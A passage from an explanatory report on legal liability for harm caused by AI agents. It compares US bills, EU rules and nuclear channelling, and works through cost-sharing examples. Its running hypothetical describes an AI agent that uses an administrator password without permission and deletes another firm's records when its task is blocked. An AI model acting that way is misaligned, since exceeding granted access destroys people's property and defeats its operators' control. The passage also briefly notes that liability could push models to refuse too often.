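The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a July 2026 draft bill that any American state could adopt. It would treat a highly capable, general-purpose AI model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. As under California's AB 316, no defendant could avoid liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously. The institute has also drafted a strict liability bill.

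If a court finds the model defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable. The bill's "deployers" include anyone who uses or operates the model, so the term would cover both the operator in version A and a private person using the model at home. That private person could in principle owe the whole award after one careless instruction.

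To divide the loss among the defendants, a court must consider four factors:

- how far each one's contribution to the model's capabilities, configuration or deployment was a proximate cause of the harm;
- how far its decisions contributed to the defect;
- what information it had access to about the model's behaviour and risks;
- how close its actions were to the harm, in time and in function.

These factors give more guidance than Colorado's "relative fault", but they can favour different parties. The third usually increases the developer's share and the fourth the operator's. The bill doesn't assign weights to the factors. Suppose a judge in version A divided responsibility under each factor as follows, and then averaged the results.

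| Factor | Developer | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the harm | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Contribution to the defect | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Access to information | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Closeness to the harm | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Payment, equal weights** | $408,333 | $308,333 | $283,333 |
| **Payment, closeness given half the weight** | $305,556 | $305,556 | $388,889 |

The first factor also assumes that proximate cause comes in degrees, and the bill bases contribution claims on each party's "proportionate causal contribution". In version A, all three failures were equally necessary, so a court would have to use the other factors to assign the parties different shares. The fourth factor resembles Michael Moore's view that the cause closest to the harm counts most. Giving that cause the most weight can turn the nearest human into a moral crumple zone.

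A developer would not count as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered its model and the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The developer would have to prove that the alteration changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify, and neither would any modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to modify would therefore have difficulty using this defence.

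Like Colorado's law, the bill restricts indemnity clauses, but only those that protect the model's developer. Deployers could still ask the developer to cover their liability.

The bill addresses missing evidence more directly than the Directive. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer failed to produce the relevant records, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the records would have counted against the developer. Erasing the logs after 30 days would then put the developer at risk instead of protecting it. The judge would decide whether to draw the inference and how much it proved. The record-keeping duty would apply only to developers, although a deployer or an operator often holds the evidence of who gave an agent its permissions.

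### Version A under the three texts

Suppose again that the deployer is insolvent and the court assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the operator. The Colorado figures are based on the assumptions that the law covered deleted records, which it does not, and that several liability applied.

| Rule | Owner collects | Developer bears | Operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
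| Colorado | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Directive, business records | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Directive, private records, operator contributes its 30% | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Directive, private records, operator contributes nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Model bill | $1,000,000 | $200,000 to $700,000 | $300,000 to $800,000 |

In Colorado, the court would choose the percentages and decide whether anyone had used the model in an unintended way. If the developer's documentation prohibited deletions without a person's approval, the developer could argue that it owed nothing. The law doesn't specify what would then happen to the developer's 20%. If the court divided it between the others in proportion to their fault, the operator's share would rise to $375,000. Otherwise the owner would collect only $300,000.

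The figures for private records assume that the records' owners never used them for work and that their material losses came to $1,000,000. The owners could recover the full amount from the developer if the model was a defective component. The developer could raise the component maker's defence that the deployer's design caused the defect in the agent. A judge would have to decide whether the agent was unsafe because the model deleted data when something blocked its task, or because no person had to confirm the deletion. Both are true, but the developer's own test results make the defence hard to sustain because they show that the model had the fault before the deployer built on it. National law would then determine whether the operator had to contribute.

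Under the model bill, joint liability applies only if the court finds the AI model itself defective. The court would also have to decide whether deleted data counts as damaged property, because the bill leaves that to existing state law. The table gives ranges because the bill does not specify which of the reallocation rules described earlier, if any, applies to the insolvent deployer's share.

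## Laws and bills that put liability on one party or shield it

A law can make one party liable for all of a loss instead of dividing the loss among several, an approach lawyers call channelling. The established example is nuclear power, where the company running a reactor is liable for the damage from an accident even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it.

### How nuclear law does it

Many national laws on nuclear accidents follow two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. The operator of the nuclear plant is strictly liable, and victims cannot sue the firms that designed, built or supplied it. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, and many countries cap what it owes. The operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows this, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

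This simplifies claims, because a farmer with contaminated land has to prove that the contamination came from the plant, but not which of several hundred suppliers made a mistake, or whether anyone did. It also avoids years of argument over each party's share of responsibility.

Having a single liable party also makes insurance easier to arrange. Insurers limit how much money they will risk on any one reactor, and they can put all of it behind one policy instead of splitting it among suppliers' separate policies against the same accident. The American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, gets a similar result by letting suppliers be liable but having the operator's cover pay the damages they owe.

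Channelling liability to one party does not ensure that it can pay. Japanese law made the plant's operator, TEPCO, solely liable for the 2011 Fukushima accident, and a Tokyo court rejected claims against the companies that had built the reactors. TEPCO needed trillions of yen in government support to compensate the victims.

Nuclear law holds the operator of a reactor liable and shields the companies that built it. Most AI proposals, by contrast, would hold developers liable and shield those who run the systems. Few companies run reactors, and only a handful train the most capable AI models, whereas millions of firms and people run AI systems. In both fields, the obvious party to hold liable belongs to a group small enough to supervise and insure.

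### Bills that name only the developer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill from July 2026 that any American state could adopt. It would classify developing and releasing frontier AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that also includes blasting with explosives. A developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model was defective, whereas the institute's product liability bill requires proof of a defect.

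The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over twelve months, so a series of smaller accidents could count as a catastrophe.

Only a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, can be liable under the bill. Unaffiliated deployers, distributors, cloud companies and ordinary users are exempt. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they are jointly and severally liable and can seek contribution from one another. The factors for dividing the loss are much the same as those in the institute's product liability bill, but leave out the two about the defect and access to information.

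The ARCH Act channels liability less than its exemptions suggest. It adds a claim against developers but preserves every existing one, so a victim could still sue a careless deployer for negligence. It also does not require developers to hold insurance, although concentrating insurance is one of the main reasons for channelling in nuclear law. If a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, victims could claim from other developers of the same model, if there were any. Otherwise they would have to prove that somebody else was at fault.

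A federal proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would also put liability on the developer. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agent harms them. The owner of the records in version A is such a third party, since it had no dealings with the developer. Under a rule of this kind, the owner would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but it would still have to prove that the model was a cause of the loss.

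### A deployer held in reserve

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would make the developer primarily liable, with the deployer as a substitute. It would let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect unless a deployer's substantial modification was the only cause of the harm. Unlike the EU's Product Liability Directive, the bill would also cover purely financial loss.

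In this bill, a "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, so the term includes the operator in version A. The company that built the agent would probably count as a second developer, because it designed an AI product of its own.

Deployers are liable for their own conduct only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it, so carelessness is not enough. A deployer that did neither can ask to be dismissed from the case, and the court must agree if the developer is a party and able to pay. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer can owe everything the developer would have owed. It may then claim that money back from the developer, though the claim is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

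In version A, the operator ignored a warning but did not deliberately misuse the agent. If the developer and the company that built the agent were both solvent, the court would dismiss the operator from the case. If both were bankrupt, the operator could owe the full $1,000,000, for their failures rather than its own. The operator's liability would depend on the other companies' finances, not on the exposed password. This protects victims well, but it is hard to defend as a judgement about responsibility.

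The bill also has drafting problems. When a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, it makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. That contradicts the usual meaning of joint and several liability, and an indivisible injury has no such portions. The company that owns the records might also be unable to sue, because the bill refers to harm to businesses but gives only individuals and attorneys general the right to sue.

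The bill would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, terms that can leave deployers liable to customers with little recourse against developers. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, whenever the harm occurred, according to a summary by the Senate Judiciary Committee. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would also allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers while overriding state AI rules, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

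### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. At the end of that September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that the president called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

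This policy works only if existing law reaches the companies, which many lawyers doubt. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and nobody may have intended what an agent did. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, the law may hold nobody responsible. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), he proposes three changes to the law. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

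Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents, because it requires a wrong by the employee and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers giving agents such duties, partly so that courts could hold someone else liable when an agent breaches them.

Weil's warning is strongest for criminal law and for accidents in which everyone took reasonable care. Civil law already reaches further than the hacking statute. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. All three parties in version A could also be liable for negligence if a court found that they had a duty to protect the owner from financial loss. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate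 subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to such cases. He still encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he wanted it to cover deployers as well as developers when AI-related cyberattacks cause death or serious injury.

Hawley, who chaired that hearing, and Senator Chris Murphy want to amend the hacking statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act sets different tests for operators and developers, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable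 of hacking. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

The test for developers is close to ordinary negligence, an unusually low bar for a crime. When Hawley first described the plan, he spoke of "reckless" design, which is harder to prove. The senators announced the bill on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that day that they had introduced it, but the next day LaCasse described it as still planned.

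In version A, the agent used an administrator's password without permission, which could be a hacking offence if a person did it. The operator would probably escape liability because it knew that the password was exposed but not that the agent would use it. The developer knew that its model deleted data, but prosecutors would have to show that the developer should have known the model could access systems without permission.

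### Bills that shield the developer

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for almost the same disasters that the ARCH Act covers.

| | ARCH Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same, or a computing cost above $100 million |
| Harm to people | 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries | 100 deaths or serious injuries |
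| Harm to property | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| How the harm happened | Any way | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or autonomous conduct that would be a crime for a person |
| Developer's liability | Strict | None, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly |

To qualify for the shield, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments. These conditions are fairly easy to meet. The developer writes its own protocol and may redact parts of it. The conditions do not apply if the developer sees no material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency evaluate its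 models.

Oddly, under the threshold, a developer whose carelessness led to 99 deaths and no other injuries would have no shield, but with one more death it could owe nothing. Nuclear law also shields suppliers from liability for disasters, but it makes an insured operator strictly liable to victims, while SB 3444 does not provide a substitute defendant.

OpenAI supported the bill, PPC Land reported. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, opposed it, citing a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois rejected exempting AI companies from liability, according to a WIRED article quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). As Wisor describes it, the poll question left out the bill's conditions, so the poll is weaker evidence about this shield. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). A week later,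 legislators finished passing a different bill that requires large developers to undergo audits and report incidents (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would create a narrower federal shield. It would protect a developer from civil claims over an AI tool's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the tool to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical information about the model and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk even when trained professionals use their products.

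The argument has some force where the professional can check the output, as a lawyer can look up a cited case. It is weaker when the tool reads a scan better than the doctor does. The doctor would then be held responsible for an error that only the developer could have found or fixed, much like the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. The RISE Act would not affect version A, where no professional was advising a client.

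These federal proposals will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though members could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Version A, two thousand times

A single loss of $1,000,000 is far too small for either the ARCH Act or SB 3444 to apply. But one flawed model can cause the same accident at many firms. Suppose the deployer sold its agent to 2,000 client firms, and within a year each of them destroyed records worth $1,000,000 in the same way as in version A, for a total of $2 billion. Assume also that deleted records count as property, that the developer's model is large enough for both bills, and that for each accident a jury would assign 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the now bankrupt deployer and 30% to the client firm involved.

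| Rule | Owners collect | Developer bears | Client firms bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, no special law | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
| Developer only (ARCH Act) | $2 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| Shield, several liability, developer keeps its 20% of the fault | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| Shield, several liability, jury leaves the developer out | $750 million | $0 | $750 million |
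| Shield, joint and several liability | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |

The developer-only row shows the result if the owners use only the new claim. The ARCH Act lets a developer seek contribution from other developers, but does not address whether the developer can recover money from careless client firms under ordinary state law. If a court allowed such recovery, the client firms would pay part of the damages.

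The shield rows differ because SB 3444 does not specify what happens to the developer's share. If jurors may still assign fault to a developer that nobody can sue, the owners lose that share under several liability. Under joint and several liability, each client firm instead pays for the developer's and deployer's failures as well as its own.

The developer might lose the shield, because it released the model after seeing it delete data in testing, and a court could call that reckless. Much of the litigation would then be about how serious the test results looked at the time. Laws that name or excuse one party are meant to avoid this kind of dispute over fault.

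### Whether to name one party

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for naming developers because victims cannot see the design and testing decisions made inside a laboratory, and small companies that build on a model have little ability to test or repair it. Both points apply to version A. The owner of the records would need the developer's test results to prove negligence, and neither the deployer nor the client firm could have retrained the model.

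But the developer did not give the agent its delete rights or leave the password in a readable file. A developer that sells to thousands of companies cannot check how each one sets permissions, whereas the operator could have removed the password in minutes. If the developer pays for all the damage, deployers and operators have less reason to take such precautions, unless they fear losing their own data or customers.

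The objection is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A start-up or a client firm could not pay a large share of a $2 billion loss, so victims lose little if it is exempt. The ARCH Act also still allows negligence claims against deployers, so they would keep some reason to be careful. The case for excusing the operator altogether is weak for a single loss the size of version A, which the operator can pay. The institute's own product liability bill, which covers ordinary losses too, keeps deployers liable alongside developers.

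Developers can reply that uncapped strict liability could exceed any insurance they could buy. Nuclear law addresses this concern by limiting liability and providing public money, while still leaving victims a defendant to sue. A cap would address the concern more directly than SB 3444's shield, because victims would at least collect up to the limit.

### Models that nobody can recall

The case for making the developer liable changes when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own hardware. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, correct faults or cut off a customer. It can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies.

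The ARCH Act would make a developer that releases the weights of a frontier model strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of that model or of any model derived from it. Suppose a small company removes the safeguards from such a model and criminals use the result to cause $2 billion in damage. Under the bill, the original developer would owe all of it and the small company would owe nothing, although the company might still be liable for negligence. The developer could argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that would be difficult because people often remove safeguards from open models.

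The bill doesn't say whether the five-year limit overrides another clause, which makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their frontier models with no time limit from release. The bill also counts distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, as a way of deriving a model. A developer that never released its weights could therefore share liability for harm from a rival's distilled model, unless a court found its contribution too remote.

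Under the AI LEAD Act, if an American company built a product on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and American courts could not reach Moonshot, the American company could owe whatever damages Moonshot would have owed. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, but a developer that only posts model files online may have little reason to comply.

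More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say improve defences and transparency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks open models are more likely to weaken them, according to the Taiwanese report by 葉. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

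Strict liability could come close to a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models. Once the weights are published, a developer cannot recall them or make downloaded copies safer, so its main ways to reduce its liability are to build better safeguards beforehand or not to publish. If nobody knows how to make safeguards that users can't remove, not publishing is the only reliable option.

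## How the split changes each party's spending on safety

Liability affects routine safety decisions as well as the choice to publish a model's weights. For example, whether a deployer adds a confirmation step depends partly on how much of a loss it expects to bear. The period before the accident in version A illustrates this.

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying the $1,000,000 of records if nobody takes precautions, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Each year, it would cost the developer $5,000 to make the model stop and ask, the deployer $4,000 to add a confirmation step, and the operator $6,000 to keep passwords out of the agent's reach. Any one of these precautions would prevent the loss, so the best outcome is for the deployer to spend $4,000 and the others nothing.

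### When nobody's share is large enough

If all three parties are strictly liable, can pay and know these figures, each expects to pay $3,333 a year under equal shares. The deployer could prevent the whole expected loss of $10,000 by spending $4,000, but it would save only its own $3,333, so it does nothing. The other two would lose even more by acting, so they do nothing either.

The deployer has a reason to act only if its share is above 40%, the developer only if its share is above 50%, and the operator only if its share is above 60%. The verdicts imagined earlier therefore lead to different precautions.

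| Split (developer, deployer, operator) | Expected payments if nobody acts | Who acts | Yearly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $3,333 each | Nobody | $10,000 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | $6,000, $2,000, $2,000 | Developer | $5,000 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | $2,000, $3,000, $5,000 | Nobody | $10,000 |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | $2,000, $5,000, $3,000 | Deployer | $4,000 |

The Shapley value also gives each party a third in version A, so under strict liability it would leave the records unprotected. The good incentives it creates in the economic model mentioned earlier do not extend to this case.

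The parties could correct a bad split by contract. With equal shares, the developer and the operator could each pay the deployer $500 a year to add the confirmation step. The deployer's net cost would fall to $3,000, less than the $3,333 it would otherwise expect to pay, and the other two would each save a net $2,833. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, in general, the legal rule matters less when bargaining is easy. But a developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to negotiate with each one, and it can't easily check whether people read the confirmation requests before approving them.

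### Why one loss cannot motivate everyone

In Version A, only one party needs to act, so a single large share is enough. Suppose instead that each party can take a small step that costs $1,000 a year and lowers the expected loss by $2,000, whatever the others do. All three should take it. Under strict liability, each will do so only if its share is above 50%. The shares add up to 100%, so at most one can be above 50%, and at most one party will act.

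The same problem arises when parties can spend a little more or a little less. A party with share *s* keeps spending until its last dollar reduces the total expected loss by 1/*s* dollars. With a one-third share, it stops when another dollar would still have prevented almost $3 of harm. It would need a 100% share to continue until its last dollar prevented only a dollar of harm. Three parties would therefore need shares totaling 300%, the same total as in the earlier case where each was a but-for cause of the whole loss.

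The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result for teams whose members share what they produce. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls the assumption behind it budget balance, meaning that the members' shares always add up to the team's output. Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*, solves the problem by bringing in an outsider who runs a scheme that does not balance. For the three small steps, a court could charge each party the full $1,000,000 after an accident, giving one payment to the owner of the records and two to the state. Each party would then save $2,000 by spending $1,000. But the parties and the owner would have a strong reason to settle privately and keep the accident quiet, since they could then share the $2,000,000 that would have gone to the state.

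The result assumes that parties care only about their average costs. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that a balanced scheme can sometimes work if they also dislike risk. One such scheme is a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when the team does badly. A court could hardly excuse one careless defendant to deter the others, so this exception is of little use in dividing damages.

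### How negligence gets around the problem

Under negligence, a party that took reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the law requires all three small steps, and the developer and the operator take theirs. If the deployer skips its step, it is the only careless party and has nobody to share the damages with. Even if it pays only for accidents that the step would have prevented, spending $1,000 on the step saves it $2,000. The same is true of the other two. Each party therefore faces 100% of the cost of its own carelessness, although the shares in any actual verdict still add up to 100%.

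The exact split matters less if courts set the right standard of care, because nobody owes damages if everyone meets it. William Landes and Richard Posner developed this argument in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980). They distinguished accidents in which every party should take care from "alternative care" accidents, in which only one should.

Version A is a case of alternative care, where the standard is easy to get wrong. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Judged one at a time, all three parties fail this test, because their precautions cost $5,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the expected loss is $10,000. But if a court would find all three careless and divide the loss equally, each again expects to pay $3,333, so nobody acts and negligence works no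 better than strict liability.

To get the right result, the court would have to decide that only the deployer should have acted. The deployer would then expect to pay $10,000 and would add the confirmation step. In a case like this, setting the right standard already means choosing a split, with 100% for one party.

### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea central to the economics of accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In version A, the least-cost avoider is the deployer. In version B, it is the developer, who can prevent the loss for $5,000, while the deployer and the operator would have to act together at a total cost of $10,000.

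The answer also depends on how many clients share the cost of a repair. Suppose the developer's $5,000 is one client's share of a $2,000,000 retraining that serves 400 clients, while the deployer's $4,000 is a separate cost for each client. At 500 clients, the two precautions cost the same. At 2,000 clients, the retraining costs $1,000 per client, and the developer becomes the least-cost avoider even in version A. This favours putting more liability on developers of widely used models, but only for faults that a developer can repair once for everyone. The argument does not apply to passwords, which each operator has to remove for itself.

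A party also has to know that it could prevent the accident. The deployer cannot judge whether a confirmation step is worth adding if the danger appears only in the developer's test results. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. If the developer has found a flaw and kept it to itself, the developer is that party, even if a confirmation step would be cheaper. Liability would also give the developer a reason to tell its deployers about the flaw.

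### When courts cannot set the right standard

Suppose the deployer thinks a court would be only 30% likely to call the missing confirmation step careless. Even if the deployer would then owe the whole loss, it expects to pay only $3,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the step out. Uncertainty can also make a company too cautious, if spending more on safety than the danger justifies would make it much less likely to lose in court.

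A party can breach its duty of care even when it follows common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none either, but the court still found a breach because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, could similarly influence courts. That would make the legal standard more predictable, provided the framework is specific enough to show whether an agent needs a confirmation step.

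Some precautions are also hard for a court to see. A judge can find out whether an agent had a confirmation step, but not easily whether engineers followed up every odd result in testing. If $1,000 of extra follow-up would lower the expected loss by $3,000, but no court would notice its absence, negligence gives the developer no reason to pay for it. Strict liability gives the developer a reason if its share of the liability is more than a third.

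Courts applying a negligence rule also tend to overlook how much of an activity someone does. Suppose a careful operator can earn $300 by running an additional batch of tasks that leaves outsiders with an expected loss of $500. The operator runs the batch under negligence, because it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, but not under strict liability if it has to bear the whole loss.

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on AI developers

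Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, relies on this last weakness. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the danger, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to take the same narrow approach to AI, asking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. Under strict liability, the company has to consider both questions, because it pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

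Weil also argues that outsiders need this protection more than users do. A dissatisfied customer can switch to a competitor, but an outsider such as the owner of the records cannot. Strict liability does not require people to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is, because the company pays for the harm that actually happens. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill based on a narrow form of the idea.

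In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence, mainly because AI models benefit many people who do not pay the developer for those benefits. If the batch of tasks above also gave other people $400 of free benefits, it would do more good than harm, but strict liability would stop it. Ramakrishnan's examples include a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used a dosing answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse far too often.

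The economist Steven Shavell answers this objection by proposing to keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would still gain by suppressing each risky answer, and that no government could design a subsidy for each kind of answer. Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing for information and advice, but much less so for version A, because most of the benefit of a file-handling agent goes to the firm that pays for it, and nobody benefits when it deletes someone else's records.

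Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The precedent is helpful but narrow. A model that is useful to millions of people and occasionally disastrous for a stranger is not too harmful for anyone to use, so a court would have to go further than *Lance* to find its release negligent.

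The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, and a more aggressive version would make the developer prove that it was careful. The owner of the records might then have little more to prove about the model than under strict liability. But the developer would still have a reason to test, because it could avoid paying by showing that it had tested well.

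Both negligence and strict liability can discourage a company from looking for danger, because test results can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability may also give developers more reason to avoid leaving evidence. A developer that serves its model from its own computers keeps logs that can connect the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights instead, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. In a negligence case, a jury might hold that choice against the developer because it is the riskier form of release. Strict liability removes this deterrent but leaves the advantage of having less evidence.

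### Parties with too little to lose

All of these incentives depend on the parties being able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident as if it cost $30,000. In Shavell's model, such an injurer under strict liability takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as they rise. Under negligence, it does the same at low levels of assets, but its care jumps to the efficient level once its assets pass a threshold that is still below the possible harm.

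Suppose the deployer is the only liable party, and a $4,000 confirmation step halves the yearly chance of the loss, from 1% to 0.5%. The step is worth taking because it reduces the expected loss by $5,000, more than it costs. Under strict liability, the deployer still has to pay for any accident that happens, up to the value of its assets. The step therefore reduces its expected payment by only 0.5% of its assets, and the deployer saves money only if it has more than $800,000. Under negligence, taking the step removes the deployer's liability and saves it 1% of its assets, so it needs only $400,000 to cover the cost.

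This advantage depends on Shavell's assumption that a careless party pays for every accident, including those that care would not have prevented. If courts could identify and exclude those accidents, skipping the step would cost the deployer only 0.5% of its assets under negligence too, and the two rules would give the same threshold. In practice, rerunning an AI agent rarely shows clearly whether care would have prevented the harm, and Ramakrishnan points out that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. The advantage probably survives, but partly because courts make careless defendants pay for some harm they did not cause.

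Insurance does not always solve the problem, because poor companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a party that is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and one that dislikes risk buys it only above a certain level of wealth. Once insured, that party takes proper care if the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the premium. An insurer could check whether an agent's confirmation step is switched on, but checking whether the operator's employees think before they click "approve" would be much harder.

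### Joint liability when the deployer is insolvent

Suppose the deployer has no assets and takes no precautions, and a court would again assign 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the operator. The table shows what each solvent party would pay under the rules described earlier, multiplied by the 1% chance of the loss.

| Rule | Developer expects to pay | Operator expects to pay | Who acts |
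|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2,000 | $3,000 | Nobody |
| Joint, shortfall split equally | $4,500 | $5,500 | Nobody |
| Joint, shortfall split by fault | $4,000 | $6,000 | Nobody gains by acting |
| Joint, owner collects from developer | $7,000 | $3,000 | Developer |
| Joint, owner collects from operator | $2,000 | $8,000 | Operator |

Sharing the shortfall is fairer to the defendants but gives neither enough reason to act. Leaving the whole shortfall with whichever defendant the owner chooses is cruder, but it does protect the records, provided that defendant can predict the choice. For example, if the developer is the richest defendant and the owner would always pursue the richest, the developer knows in advance that it will pay.

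The party left with the shortfall must also be able to pay it. If the operator's assets were only $500,000, it could expect to pay at most $5,000 a year, so it would no longer spend $6,000 on passwords, even in the last row. One company's insolvency can thus weaken another's precautions. In *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990), Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz found that neither joint nor several liability gives better incentives in every case. Which is better depends on how much each party can pay and whether liability is strict.

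According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint liability where one party can supervise the others, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors, and proportionate shares where the parties act independently. Joint liability therefore makes more sense for a developer that hosts its own model than for one that has published the weights and can no longer supervise anyone.

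### Harm that no company could pay for

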